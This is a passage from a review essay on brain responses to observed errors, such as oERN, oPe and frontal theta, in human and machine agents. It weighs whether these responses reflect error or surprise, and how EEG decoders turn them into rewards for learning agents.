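Albrecht and Bellebaum tried to separate the two explanations by making the game harder in half the trials, where each move of the shells took 255 milliseconds instead of 850. They told observers that the player would have to guess more often in the fast trials. An observer who thinks the player is guessing has little reason to expect either choice, so an effect of expectation should shrink in those trials. Albrecht and Bellebaum argue that an effect of vicarious error should not shrink, because the same choice counts as a mistake for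 the player at both speeds.

The second half of this argument is doubtful, because a player who has lost track of the ball has no firm belief to act against. Neither choice is much of a slip from his point of view, and an observer who shared it might also respond less in the fast trials.

The analysis covered 33 of the 38 participants. Trials with and without the trick came in separate blocks, and the observers knew which kind was coming. Sometimes the game stopped before the player chose, and the observers had to say where he would point. They expected a correct choice more often without the trick than with it, by about 35 percentage points in slow trials and about 15 in fast trials. The higher speed therefore weakened their expectations as intended, although its effect was reliable only in trials without the trick.

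Albrecht and Bellebaum predicted that observers' expectations would shape a negative component of the brain recordings that peaked about 335 milliseconds after the choice, but the component did not show the predicted pattern. In fast trials it was larger after errors than after correct choices (*p* = 0.033), and in slow trials accuracy made no reliable difference. If anything, this looks like a response to error that appears when observers have little idea what to expect.

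A negative component at about 159 milliseconds matched the prediction more closely. Albrecht and Bellebaum had not planned to analyse it, but did so because the averaged curves seemed to differ there. The less a person had expected a choice, the larger the component was (*p* = 0.034), though expectation accounted for only a small part of the variation. In slow trials, the more empathetic observers showed the same pattern as Kobza and Bellebaum's volunteers.

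In fast trials, the pattern reversed. Without the trick, correct choices evoked a larger negativity than errors, even though the observers had said they expected correct choices. With the trick, errors tended to evoke the larger negativity, but the difference was not significant.

Neither explanation predicted a reversal. Albrecht and Bellebaum suggest that observers compared fast trials with slow ones and so unknowingly underestimated the probability of the more likely outcome. This is possible, since neutral feedback in Hoy and colleagues' study also evoked brain responses that seemed to depend on an expectation people did not report. But if researchers can assume an unreported expectation whenever the reported one doesn't fit the data, they can explain almost any result.

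Albrecht and Bellebaum conclude that the early component reflects expectation and not vicarious error, since the speed of the shells affected it. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because they chose the component after seeing the data and the effect went in the wrong direction in half the trials. They also caution that the results could be a false positive.

Albrecht and Bellebaum (2021), in *Disentangling effects of expectancy, accuracy, and empathy*, provide better evidence. They used observers' answers to occasional questions to estimate how strongly each observer expected each choice on every trial. These estimates predicted the size of the frontal negativity. Adding accuracy, the presence of the trick or the observer's empathy to the statistical model did not significantly improve it. This analysis goes beyond the four cases in the table, because two choices that are equally wrong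 from the player's point of view can differ in how much the observer expected them.

Albrecht (2023), in *Modulators of the Processing of Own and Observed Actions*, notes that this effect was in a later component than the one at 159 milliseconds. The main effect was therefore in a later component in three of the group's four experiments with the game, and early in the other. Albrecht and Bellebaum suspect that it was early in that experiment because the separate blocks allowed observers to form their expectations before the trial began.

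As the session in the 2021 experiment went on, less empathetic observers became less inclined to expect the tricked player to fail. If the player was again right half the time with or without the trick, as in the earlier versions, they were learning from the evidence. More empathetic observers apparently held on to their idea of what he must be thinking. On this account, empathy changes the brain response only by changing what people expect. Empathy may not have this effect for every kind of agent. Albrecht and Bellebaum cite an experiment by Fukushima and Hiraki in which empathy affected observers' FRN when they watched humans but not when they watched computer programs.

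### Knots that unexpectedly come out right

Knots avoid the ambiguity about point of view because everyone can agree on whether someone has tied one correctly. Schiffer, Krause and Schubotz (2013), in *Surprisingly Correct*, filmed an actress tying 16 sailing, climbing and fishing knots. She had practised wrong versions as much as right ones so that her errors would look natural. Volunteers spent about ten hours learning the knots, half of them by tying and half by watching films and imagining the movements.

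The volunteers then watched the actress tie the knots in coloured ropes. Each combination of knot and colour appeared five times and always turned out the same way. For example, she might always get a bowline wrong in red rope and right in blue rope. Afterwards, in a brain scanner, they watched more films in which half of the combinations turned out the opposite way. This gave equal numbers of expected errors, unexpected errors, expected successes and unexpected successes.

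The scanner measured changes in blood oxygen, which indicate where the brain is active. In the 15 people analysed, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes was more active for unexpected outcomes than for expected ones, whether the outcomes were errors or successes. Schiffer and colleagues found the same pattern at a nearby location that earlier studies had linked to observed errors, but they detected no effect of error itself there.

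The result fits Alexander and Brown's prediction theory, but the statistics are not strong. Nothing was significant after correction for testing across the whole brain, so the finding depends on tests in selected regions. Schiffer and colleagues also tested whether the effect of surprise depended on the knot being right or wrong (*p* = 0.0512). They consider an influence of error unlikely, but with 15 people and a value that close to the usual threshold of 0.05, it would be safer to leave the question open.

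The experiment may have underestimated the effect of surprise if the expectations of the people in the scanner were weaker than intended. Schiffer and colleagues had checked what people expected in a separate group of 18, by stopping each film half a second before a right knot would start to look different from a wrong one. People tended to predict whatever outcome they had seen before, but those who were best at recognising wrong knots relied less on what they had seen. The people in the scanner were better at recognising wrong knots than this group, so they may have done the same.

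The scans cannot show whether the frontal region responds within the first second, the period that an ErrP decoder uses, because changes in blood oxygen are slow and the analysis treated each film as a single event. At a lenient threshold, other regions, in the frontal, parietal and temporal lobes and the cerebellum, were more active for wrong knots than for right ones. So the brain did seem to register that a knot was wrong, even if the region usually associated with errors responded mainly to surprise.

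### Small and large mistakes at the piano

One error can be worse than another without being much more surprising. Albrecht and Bellebaum (2023), in *Slip or fallacy?*, used this to look for a response to error in pianists. Twenty-one pianists played difficult pieces on a muted keyboard. A note one white key away from the correct one counted as a small error, and a note two white keys away counted as a large error. The pianists' own ERN averaged −1.07 microvolts for correct notes, −1.87 for small errors and −3.16 for large ones.

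Another 23 pianists then memorized one of the pieces and watched silent films of it. Across the session, each saw 6,600 correct notes, 290 small errors and 210 large errors that were suitable for analysis. Based on these frequencies, the surprise was 0.11 bits for a correct note, 4.61 bits for a small error and 5.08 bits for a large error. If an observer responded only to surprise, their response should therefore differ between errors and correct notes, but hardly between large and small errors.

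The frontal negativity averaged −0.44 microvolts for correct notes, −1.19 for small errors and −1.35 for large errors. The difference between small and large errors was not significant (*p* = 0.48). Albrecht and Bellebaum call this component the observer mediofrontal negativity instead of the oERN because they doubt that it is specific to errors. In a direct comparison, players responded more strongly than observers to large errors, but not to small errors or correct notes.

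The observers, however, may have found it hard to see how far off a finger was. They had no sound to go by, and they counted too few errors in about 77 per cent of the films. Counting accuracy did not help to explain the size of the brain response, but counting errors is not the same as judging how large they are. The lack of a difference between large and small errors in the observers is therefore weaker evidence than the clear difference in the players, who could feel their own hands move.

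Albrecht and Bellebaum suggest that the frontal cortex signals a need to adapt. A pianist who has missed by two keys has to reposition the hand before the next note, and a bigger error calls for a bigger correction. A spectator can't correct anything and can only adapt their own prediction. Albrecht and Bellebaum propose testing this with joint tasks, in which the observer has to adjust to the other person's mistakes. If they are right, someone who works alongside a robot and has to compensate for its errors might produce a brain signal that reflects error better than a spectator's does.

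### When errors outnumber correct actions

These experiments all manipulate what people expect or how bad an error is. In *Error, rather than its probability, elicits specific electrocortical signatures*, Pezzetta, Nicolardi and Tidoni (2018) made errors more common than correct actions and obtained the best evidence that observers respond to error itself.

Twenty-five volunteers sat wearing 3D glasses in a small room whose walls served as screens. They saw a virtual arm that seemed to extend from their own shoulder and reach for a glass on a table. Each movement lasted one second and was identical in every trial for the first 700 milliseconds. The hand then either grasped the glass or veered off and missed. It missed in 70 of the 100 trials. The experimenters did not tell the volunteers how often the hand would miss.

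If the volunteers' expectations had matched these frequencies, a miss would have carried 0.51 bits of surprise and a successful grasp 1.74, so a component that followed surprise should have been larger after successful grasps. The 23 people analysed showed the opposite pattern. Just after the movement ended, the voltage over the front and middle of the scalp averaged 1.76 microvolts for misses and 3.54 for grasps, so misses produced the relative negativity that researchers expect from the oERN. Frontal theta rose by about 7 per cent after misses and fell by about 8 per cent after grasps.

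Both averages were positive, so the voltage difference could also have come from an extra positive wave of the P3 family evoked by the rare grasps. The theta result is harder to explain this way. Theta responded to surprise in Sambrook and Goslin's experiment, so it should have risen after the rare grasps if frequency determined what was surprising.

Alpha, a rhythm of 8 to 12 cycles per second that tends to weaken after rare or novel events, fell by about 24 per cent over the back of the head after grasps and by 3 per cent after misses. Pezzetta and colleagues take this as a response to rarity. If they are right, the volunteers' brains had registered that grasps were rare, and the frontal signals still followed error. But the alpha difference could also have arisen because a hand closing on a glass looks different from a hand missing it. The experiment had no condition with frequent grasps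 to test this.

The late positive wave was about equally large after misses and grasps. Pezzetta suggests in *Electrocortical underpinnings of error monitoring in health and pathology* that both events stood out, misses because the action failed and grasps because they were rare. If so, a decoder that relied on this wave could not have distinguished an ordinary mistake from an unusual success.

Other experiments make the result look less general. Pezzetta notes that some earlier studies with equal numbers of correct and wrong actions found no oERN, and that others gave mixed results. If observers respond to errors no matter how common errors are, those studies should have found an oERN too.

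The first-person view may also have affected the result. *Embodying others in immersive virtual reality* (Pavone, Tieri and colleagues, 2016) used the same number of reaching movements with the proportions reversed, so that misses were rare. Seeing the arm in first person strengthened the frontal negativity and theta after misses when people felt that the virtual body was theirs. In the 2018 experiment, people who felt more in control of the arm also showed a larger negativity after misses. The volunteers may have reacted to the misses partly as if they were their own. This would help to reconcile the result with the pianist study, where the players' responses grew with the size of the error and the observers' did not. It also fits *Wronger than wrong* (2017), which reports a graded response to an avatar's errors in people who saw its actions in first person.

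The finding is therefore stronger evidence about actions that people experience partly as their own than about the actions of a robot arm across a room.

### A lifetime of successful grasps

Albrecht and Bellebaum reply to Pezzetta and colleagues that people may generally expect simple everyday actions to succeed. Someone who has seen and made many successful grasps may still expect success after 70 misses in a virtual room. On this view, the misses were surprising even though they were common, so the experiment does not separate error from surprise.

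Pezzetta's own explanation is similar. She writes that the plan for grasping an object is "deeply encoded in our daily routine", and that the brain responds when an action departs from it. So both sides think that observers compare the movement with a prediction of success. They disagree about whether the expectation that matters is the one people bring to the experiment or the one they could learn in a twenty-minute session.

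A simple model shows how much depends on the strength of the older expectation. Suppose that people start out expecting 99 per cent of grasps to succeed, and that this expectation counts as much as *n* past observations. After *k* trials with *s* successes, the expected probability of success is

*p* = (0.99 *n* + *s*) / (*n* + *k*)

If *n* is 20, people will start to expect a miss after about 49 trials, so the brain response should reverse about halfway through the session. If *n* is 1,000, they will still put the probability of success at 0.93 after all 100 trials, when a miss will carry 3.78 bits of surprise and a grasp only 0.11. A miss would become the more expected outcome only after about 2,450 trials.

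The reply is compatible with either value of *n*, and therefore with a response that reverses, fades or stays the same. It becomes testable once someone estimates *n* independently of the brain response. Researchers could do this with Schiffer and colleagues' method, by stopping the movement just before the hand can veer off and asking people whether it will reach the glass. Their answers over the session would show how quickly they lose the old expectation. The reply would gain support if people came to predict misses and the negativity after misses also disappeared, but it would be hard to defend if the negativity remained even when people confidently predicted misses.

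Defenders of the theory could still say that the brain holds an expectation that the person does not report, as Albrecht and Bellebaum did for the fast trials of the shell game. Albrecht and Bellebaum cite a feedback experiment by Ferdinand and colleagues that gives some independent reason to take this seriously. More than half of the participants afterwards believed that negative feedback had been more frequent, yet the FRN was about as large for unexpected positive feedback as for unexpected negative feedback. But researchers would need to measure an unreported expectation separately, for example by how fast people react to each outcome. Otherwise, every response to a frequent error would count as evidence of a hidden expectation, and no result could count against the theory.

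The disagreement would become one about words if people's responses to misses stayed the same after thousands of trials in which they knew a miss was coming. The supposed expectation would then be a standard for how a grasp should go rather than an estimate of how likely each outcome was, and an engineer could treat the response as a response to error, at least for familiar actions. If the response instead faded over weeks of use, a laboratory session of 100 trials would be a misleading guide to how well it lasts.

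Brain damage offers another possible test, because it may weaken the long-standing expectation itself. People with limb apraxia have trouble carrying out or imitating skilled movements. *Brain Dynamics of Action Monitoring in Higher-Order Motor Control Disorders* reports that they had weaker error signals when they watched an avatar's mistakes from a first-person view, and that theta was lower in people with more severe apraxia. Losing a strong expectation of how the movement should go could explain these findings, but it would also make it harder to recognise that the movement is wrong, so the result doesn't favour either explanation.

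An unfamiliar action would be a cleaner test. Experimenters could teach people a new knot, as Schiffer and colleagues did, and then show them far more failures than successes from the start. People would know how the knot should be tied but would have no lifetime of successful examples to outweigh the failures. If failures still evoked the larger negativity after people had come to predict them, a lifelong expectation could not be the reason. If successes evoked it instead, the misses in virtual reality probably had their effect because of people's long experience with glasses.

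## Watching a machine, and growing used to its errors

If an unfamiliar computer program often makes mistakes, people watching it can learn to expect them within a single session. When people watch a hand reach for a glass, their memories of successful reaches might interfere with this learning. Experimenters can also set a program's error rate exactly. Programs are therefore useful for testing whether the brain's response to an error shrinks once the observer expects the machine to make mistakes.

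### Reliable and unreliable algorithms

In *Learning From the Slips of Others* (2018), Ewart de Visser and colleagues had volunteers watch four simulated algorithms do a version of the flanker task. An arrow appeared, and about 600 milliseconds later one of two small circles lit up to show which direction the algorithm had chosen. Two of the algorithms were right 90 per cent of the time and the other two 60 per cent. The cover story was that top programmers had written one algorithm at each accuracy level and poor programmers had written the other. The analysis covered 19 people, who each watched 1,920 choices, of which 480 were errors.

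The oERN depended only on whether the choice was correct. The voltage in its time window averaged −0.01 microvolts after errors and 2.03 after correct choices (*p* = 0.008), and the algorithm's reliability had no significant effect. The oPe depended on both correctness and reliability. The table gives its average size in microvolts and the surprise of each outcome for someone who had learned the algorithm's reliability.

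| Algorithm is right | Surprise of an error | Surprise of a correct choice | oPe after errors | oPe after correct choices | Difference in oPe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 3.32 bits | 0.15 bits | 6.29 | 0.20 | 6.09 |
| 60% of the time | 1.32 bits | 0.74 bits | 3.61 | 1.23 | 2.38 |

The same error evoked an oPe 43 per cent smaller when an unreliable algorithm made it. The oPe still differed between that algorithm's errors and its correct choices (*p* = 0.008). The cover stories did not affect either component, and people's trust ratings soon came to reflect each algorithm's actual performance.

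Expectation may still affect the oERN. De Visser and colleagues point out that the oERN is smaller than the oPe, so noise may have hidden an effect of reliability.

In *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026) ran a follow-up with 24 employees of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, using letters instead of arrows. A white S or H appeared, followed by the program's answer in yellow, which was correct if the two letters matched. Each person watched four blocks of 160 answers, two with a program that was right 90 per cent of the time and two with one that was right 60 per cent.

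Stites and colleagues predicted that the reliable program's errors would evoke a larger oERN and oPe, but they found neither. The voltage in the oERN's time window did not differ significantly between errors and correct answers (*p* = 0.62). The oPe was larger after errors (*p* < 0.001), but by a similar amount at both levels of reliability. Only the late positive component, measured at 500 to 700 milliseconds, depended on reliability. It was clearly larger after errors than after correct answers at 90 per cent reliability, but the difference was not significant at 60 per cent.

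That last result doesn't show that the difference had vanished. The *p*-value at 60 per cent was 0.16 after a correction for making several comparisons. On its own, the same difference would have fallen just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The late response to errors probably shrank a good deal and may not have disappeared. (The number of people behind these tests is also slightly unclear, because the paper mentions removing two participants but its statistics imply that 24 remained.)

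### One name, two time windows

The experiments appear to disagree about whether the oPe fades when errors are common, partly because they use the name for responses at different times. De Visser and colleagues measured the oERN at 202 to 242 milliseconds and the oPe at 286 to 346. Stites and colleagues measured their oPe at 200 to 250 milliseconds, almost the same window as De Visser's oERN. In both experiments, the response at a little over 200 milliseconds distinguished errors from correct choices however reliable the machine was, and a later response also depended on how common errors were.

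Errors made the early voltage more negative with the arrows and more positive with the letters, so the early responses are very unlikely to be the same process. This makes it hard to explain the results as one early process for error and one later process for surprise.

Alternatively, the early response to letters may simply have been a response to the change of letter, since a correct answer repeated the letter that people had just seen and a wrong answer replaced it with another. In that case, reliability would not be expected to affect the response. A version of the task in which the other letter counted as the correct answer would settle this, because only a response to error would then follow a repeated letter.

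The missing oERN is harder to explain. Stites and colleagues suggest that people were sometimes unsure whether an answer was right, which might have produced a negativity after correct answers too. This seems unlikely to fully explain the result, given how easy the task was. They also cite Somon and colleagues, who found an oERN difference in the flanker task only when observers saw the central symbol's neighbours as well as the symbol itself. But the volunteers who watched the arrows saw only the central one and still showed an oERN.

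Other work suggests that the oERN does not reliably accompany machine errors. In *The Bodily Appearance of a Virtual Partner*, Pesci, Moreau and colleagues (2025) had 20 people coordinate a key press with an animated figure that changed its grip partway through 30 per cent of its movements. They found no oERN in any condition, although a change of grip is not exactly an error. An early oPe did appear. It varied with whether the partner looked like a body or a set of connected dots, but only when people had to predict the movement to know which key to press. Most of the studies of watched systems in *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* found an oERN or FRN, an oPe, or both. An observer can evidently register a machine's error without producing every component, and the later components are the most likely to fade.

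### Errors that people could have predicted

An observer who knows only a program's error rate cannot predict when it will make a mistake. In two of the four blocks, Stites and colleagues made the errors more predictable by concentrating them on one letter. In the 60 per cent version, the program got one letter wrong 16 times out of 80 and the other 48 times out of 80, so an error on the worse letter was more likely than a correct answer. An error on that letter carried 0.74 bits of surprise, compared with 2.32 bits for an error on the better letter. In the 90 per cent version, the program made 4 errors on one letter and 12 on the other. Half the participants also learned in advance which letter the program handled better.

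The oPe and the late positive component were about as large after errors on the worse letter as after errors on the better one, and the advance notice had no detectable effect on the response.

The participants had noticed the pattern, at least when errors were common. After the uneven 60 per cent block, they rated the program as much less trustworthy on the worse letter. Stites and colleagues write in their discussion that trust ratings did not distinguish between the letters, but their results show this only for the 90 per cent block. The advance notice made no difference to the ratings, so people seem to have learned about the letters by watching. Their judgements reflected something that was missing from their brain responses, which is the reverse of Hoy and colleagues' result with neutral feedback.

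These results count against the simple claim that predictable errors go unnoticed. When an asterisk occasionally appeared on the screen, people had to say whether the previous answer had been right, and they did so correctly 93 to 97 per cent of the time in every kind of block. Their brains also responded differently to errors and correct answers at 60 per cent reliability, at least in the oPe. The late positive component shrank when errors became common overall, but not for the particular errors that people had most reason to expect.

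One explanation is that the brain's rapid response depends on an estimate of how often the program errs in general, not on a separate estimate for each letter. In the terms of Alexander and Brown's model, the brain would predict "error" as a single event, without a separate prediction for "error on the letter H". If the same is true of everyday software, the dictation program with its familiar misspelling would keep provoking a response as long as it made few other mistakes.

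That extrapolation is shaky because the comparison between letters is noisy. Each person saw only 20 errors on the better letter across the two uneven blocks, and the researchers discarded about a fifth of all trials because of noise. They could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Stites and colleagues conclude that the brain responded to the program's errors more as rare targets than as errors. This fits the effect of reliability on the late positive component, but fits the results for the letters less well. If the response simply followed rarity, it should have been larger for errors on the letter on which the program made fewer errors.

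### Wrong notes and wrong turns

Musco, Sacheli and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing errors with human and non-human agents*, raised the partner's error rate to 50 per cent. Their 24 participants lay in a brain scanner and took turns with the partner to play one note each. The partner, shown on a screen, was either a human hand or a robotic piston. A coloured cue showed participants which note it was supposed to play.

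Wrong notes evoked more activity than correct ones in the posterior medial frontal cortex and several other regions, with no significant difference between human and computer partners. This was true even in blocks where the partner's note had no effect on the participant's score. Musco and colleagues conclude that the high error rate did not override the expectation the cue had set up.

"Expectation" may not be the best word. There were only two notes, and the partner played the cued one half the time, so the cue did not help people predict the next note. It did show which note the partner ought to play, and the brain response could reflect a departure from that standard. Alternatively, people may have expected correct notes because they had practised 12 error-free trials before each run. The experiment also had no condition in which errors were rare, so it cannot show whether frequent errors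 had shrunk the response.

The consequences of an error for the observer also mattered. In some blocks, the two players had to complete a melody together, and a wrong note from the partner lost the participant a point. Participants slowed down by about 9 per cent after an error in these blocks, compared with 4 per cent when the players had separate goals. The error rate was the same in both cases, so expectations based on how often errors occurred cannot explain the difference.

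A cursor experiment suggests that a positive wave may not always mean an event was rare. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Static and Dynamic Visual Stimulations on Error Detection*, showed 19 people a red ball that moved towards a green ball 60 per cent of the time and in one of three wrong directions otherwise. A positive peak at around 300 milliseconds was larger after correct moves, even though these were more common. Xu and colleagues suggest that the peak grows when an event meets people's expectations.

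Overlapping components could also explain why the earlier positive peak was smaller after errors. That peak was measured over the front and middle of the scalp, where a negative component after errors would lower the voltage. A later positive peak, at around 800 milliseconds, was larger after errors. Because two positive peaks in the same recordings changed in opposite directions, neither polarity nor a label such as "P3" is enough to predict which of them would fade as errors became more common.

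### Why a response might fade

A response can shrink over a session even if the observer's expectations stay the same. Habituation is a weakening that comes from repetition itself, much as people stop reacting to a ticking clock. Tired or bored observers may also pay less attention, in which case they respond less to everything the machine does. These causes lead to different predictions:

| Cause | While the error rate stays the same | After a rest | When asked what the machine just did |
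|---|---|---|---|
| Updated expectations | The response levels off once people know the rate | It stays small | People answer correctly |
| Habituation | The response keeps weakening with repetition, down to some minimum | It recovers | People answer correctly |
| Loss of attention | Responses to errors and correct actions both weaken | They recover, at least for a while | People make more mistakes |

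Comparing a reliable machine with an unreliable one does not by itself separate expectation from habituation. In a block of 160 choices, the algorithms that were 60 per cent accurate made 64 errors and those that were 90 per cent accurate made 16. People watching the unreliable algorithms had more reason to expect an error, but they also had four times as many chances to get used to errors. The same problem affects the correct choices, which evoked a larger oPe when the algorithm was unreliable but were also less frequent then.

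Loss of attention is probably not the main cause of the reliability effects. It should have weakened the response to correct choices too, but that response was larger for the unreliable algorithms. In the letter experiment, people also answered the occasional questions about equally well at both levels of reliability (*p* = 0.97). Someone who had stopped watching would have done badly on these questions, but they were easy enough that someone who had merely lost interest might still have answered them correctly.

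*Learning From the Slips of Others* provides the best evidence on habituation, because its volunteers watched all four algorithms in turn and then repeated the full round twice. The reliability of each algorithm never changed, and each round contained 160 errors. The oPe after errors averaged 5.56 microvolts in the first round, 4.37 in the second and 4.92 in the third. The fall after the first round was significant (*p* = 0.03), but the third round did not differ significantly from the first (*p* = 0.24). The oERN did not change significantly across rounds.

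If people had habituated steadily, the response should have fallen again in the third round. The largest change between rounds was 1.19 microvolts, less than half the 2.68-microvolt difference between responses to errors by reliable and unreliable algorithms. Some of that 1.19 may reflect expectation, since people were still learning how reliable the algorithms were during the first round. On this evidence, repetition and fatigue over the whole session had a smaller effect than the algorithms' error rate.

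The comparison could still underestimate habituation. Volunteers switched between algorithms and did the flanker task themselves in between, so their responses had time to recover. Habituation that built up within a block and wore off before the next would look like an effect of reliability. To separate habituation from expectation, experimenters could have people watch one machine with a fixed error rate for an hour, rest, and then watch the same machine again. The response should return after the rest if it had faded through habituation, but not if it had faded because people expected errors.

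### How much is left when surprise is removed

The four oPe averages allow a rough estimate of how much of the response depends on surprise. Suppose that the voltage is

*V* = *a* + *bS* + *cE*

where *S* is surprise in bits, and *E* is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct choice. Subtracting correct choices from errors removes *a* and leaves one equation for each level of reliability:

6.09 = 3.17 *b* + *c*

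2.38 = 0.58 *b* + *c*

The solution is about 1.44 microvolts per bit of surprise and 1.54 microvolts for the error itself. Surprise would then account for about three quarters of the difference between errors and correct choices when the algorithm was right 90 per cent of the time, but only about a third when it was right 60 per cent of the time. The 1.54 microvolts for the error itself would remain even if errors and correct choices were equally common.

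This rough sketch assumes that people's expectations matched the actual error rates, and it treats any habituation within a block as an effect of surprise. A good fit is also weak evidence for it, because three adjustable parameters are fitted to only four averages.

The estimate predicts that once a machine is wrong more than about 68 per cent of the time, the greater surprise of a correct action will outweigh the effect of error, and the oPe will be larger after correct actions. At 70 per cent errors, the predicted difference is only −0.2 microvolts. Pezzetta and colleagues used that error rate with the virtual arm, and the late positive wave was about equally large after misses and grasps. The match is encouraging but could easily be a coincidence, since they measured a later wave, at a different place on the scalp, in a very different task. The early positivity in the letter experiment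 does not fit the estimate, because it did not depend significantly on reliability.

### Trust and attention over longer periods

Some evidence suggests that responses to machine errors last. Chavarriaga and colleagues report that decoders worked as well several months after calibration as they had at first. This shows that the response is stable from one session to another, but it is weaker evidence about habituation, which may wear off between sessions. Someone who works beside the same robot every day has much less time for that to happen.

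Attention could also matter more at work than in the laboratory, where people have little to do but watch and someone regularly checks that they do. De Visser and colleagues note that people who trust a machine too much become complacent. They may stop monitoring a reliable machine. Its rare errors should evoke the largest responses because they are so surprising, but they may then evoke none.

The evidence on trust itself is mixed. With the arrows, a larger oPe went with higher trust ratings. But people gave the reliable algorithms higher ratings, and those algorithms' errors also evoked a larger oPe. The analysis did not adjust for reliability, so the correlation may only reflect reliability's effect on both measures.

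Stites and colleagues avoided this problem by looking for correlations within each block. They found none for the oPe, but in the uneven 60 per cent block, people who trusted the program more showed a *smaller* difference in the late positive component between errors and correct answers (*r* = −0.49, *p* = 0.032). The researchers suggest that these people paid less attention to the errors or took them less seriously. This was the only significant result among twelve correlations, so it needs repeating. If it is confirmed, an observer's weak response to a machine's error could mean that they have learned to expect errors or that they trust the machine in spite of them, and the size of the response alone would not distinguish the two.

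## How a decoder turns the brain's response into a reward

The components in these experiments are averages over many events, but a learning agent requires feedback after each action, based on one noisy stretch of recording. A decoder uses that recording to estimate the probability that the person has just perceived an error. What the agent learns therefore depends on what raises this estimate, whichever components contribute to it.

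### From a planted error to a number

A decoder learns from labelled examples. According to Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues, experiments usually begin with 20 to 30 minutes in which the machine makes planned mistakes, typically in 20 to 30 per cent of its actions. In *Brain computer interface to distinguish between self and other related errors* (2022), Dimova-Edeleva, Ehrlich and Cheng had eleven volunteers share control of an object with a program and move it across a grid, one square at a time. A marked path showed the next correct square, so any step off the path was an error. The experimenters made the object leave the path with a probability of 25 to 35 per cent, but never twice in a row. On average, 23.3 per cent of each person's roughly 2,300 moves were errors.

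The experimenters label each recording according to whether the preceding move was correct or wrong under their rule. They don't ask the volunteers whether a move looked wrong, so a mistake that a volunteer missed still counts as an error.

Next, the engineer chooses which electrodes and what time window to use as input to the classifier. Spüler and Niethammer (2015), in *Error-related potentials during continuous feedback*, had ten people steer a cursor past falling blocks while the program sometimes changed the cursor's direction. They gave the classifier every voltage sample from 28 electrodes between 0.2 and 0.9 seconds after each event. At 512 samples per second, that is about 10,000 numbers per event.

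In the simplest case, the classifier multiplies each voltage *x*ᵢ by a weight *w*ᵢ, adds the results to a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability of error:

*z* = *b* + Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Training finds weights that make *z* high for the error recordings and low for the others. The classifier must then classify single events that were not in the training data. *Tracing Pilots' Situation Assessment by Neuroadaptive Cognitive Modeling* reports that detecting mental states in this way is typically 65 to 95 per cent accurate. Spüler and Niethammer's classifier was right about 75 per cent of the time for collisions with a block and 65 per cent for the bent course, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

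The last step turns *p* into a reward. Many systems apply a threshold and give +1 for "no error" and −1 for "error", as the controller of the robot arm with thirteen positions did. Others keep the probability. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used

*r* = 0.5 − *p*

so that a confident detection of an error costs the agent almost half a point and an uncertain one costs it very little.

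That formula assumes that the decoder returns 0.5 for an uninformative recording. But if one calibration action in five was an error and nobody corrected for the imbalance, the best estimate of the probability of error for such a recording is 0.2. The agent would then receive a reward of +0.3 without any evidence about whether its action was right.

### What the classifier uses

During training, a decoder can learn to use any voltage difference between the two classes, whatever its source. The difference may come from eye movements, the late positive wave that follows a rare event, or the way a wrong move looks on the screen.

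Engineers can test for some of these. Spüler and Niethammer trained the same kind of classifier on eye movements and on the position of the thumbstick, and it was right only 51 to 56 per cent of the time, so eye and thumb movements probably explain little of the decoder's success. The test could not rule out surprise, because the cursor's sudden change of direction was both wrong and unexpected.

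Late activity related to surprise can easily dominate a decoder's output. In the experiment with the arrow algorithms, errors and correct choices differed by about 2.0 microvolts in the oERN, and by about 6.1 in the oPe when the algorithm was 90 per cent accurate. Linear discriminant analysis, a common classifier, weights each measurement in proportion to this difference if the measurements are independent and equally noisy, so it would give the oPe about three times the weight of the oERN. Each component adds its weight times its difference to the separation between the classes, so the oPe would contribute about nine tenths of the total (6.1² ≈ 37 against 2.0² = 4). The oPe was also the component that shrank when errors became common.

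Real measurements are neither independent nor equally noisy, so the true share could be quite different. But the general point holds, because nothing in the training favours the component that best reflects error. A decoder with a long time window can also use the P300, which *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) links to surprise.

The decoder's output may also not show how large an error was. Spüler and Niethammer changed the cursor's course by 45, 90 or 180 degrees, but their classifier distinguished these angles no better than chance. An agent trained with such a decoder would get about the same penalty for a small deviation as for a complete reversal.

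### Two weights that calibration cannot separate

A simple model makes the problem precise. Let the decoder's raw output be

signal = *w*ₑ × error + *w*ₛ × surprise

This has the same form as the earlier estimate for the oPe, with error coded as 1 or 0 and surprise measured in bits, but the signal is now the decoder's output for the entire recording. The weights *w*ₑ and *w*ₛ describe how strongly that output depends on each term.

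Suppose that during calibration the observer gave every error a probability of 0.2 and every correct action a probability of 0.8. An error then carries 2.32 bits of surprise and a correct action 0.32. The average outputs are

after an error: *w*ₑ + 2.32 *w*ₛ

after a correct action: 0.32 *w*ₛ

and the difference between them is *w*ₑ + 2*w*ₛ.

If the measured difference is 2, a decoder that responds only to error (*w*ₑ = 2, *w*ₛ = 0) fits perfectly. So does one that responds only to surprise (*w*ₑ = 0, *w*ₛ = 1), or any mixture in between, such as *w*ₑ = 1 and *w*ₛ = 0.5. In these recordings surprise always equals 0.32 + 2 × error, so the two terms rise and fall together. A longer calibration, a better classifier or a test on recordings set aside from the same session would not distinguish these decoders.

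The two extreme decoders behave differently only for actions that calibration did not include. In the table, the error decoder's output includes an added constant of 0.32 so that the two decoders' outputs match during calibration.

| Action | Observer's probability | Output if only error counts | Output if only surprise counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and expected | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Wrong and unexpected | 0.2 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
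| Wrong but expected | 0.8 | 2.32 | 0.32 |
| Correct but unexpected | 0.2 | 0.32 | 2.32 |

If people expect errors at the rate *e* at which they occur, the difference becomes

*w*ₑ + *w*ₛ log₂[(1 − *e*) / *e*]

The factor multiplying *w*ₛ is 2 when 20 per cent of actions are wrong, 0.89 at 35 per cent, 0 at 50 per cent and −2 at 80 per cent. Recordings at two different error rates could therefore separate the weights in principle, but the usual calibration uses only one rate. Real expectations also vary from one action to the next, which makes error and surprise slightly less correlated, but an engineer can't use this variation without measuring the expectations.

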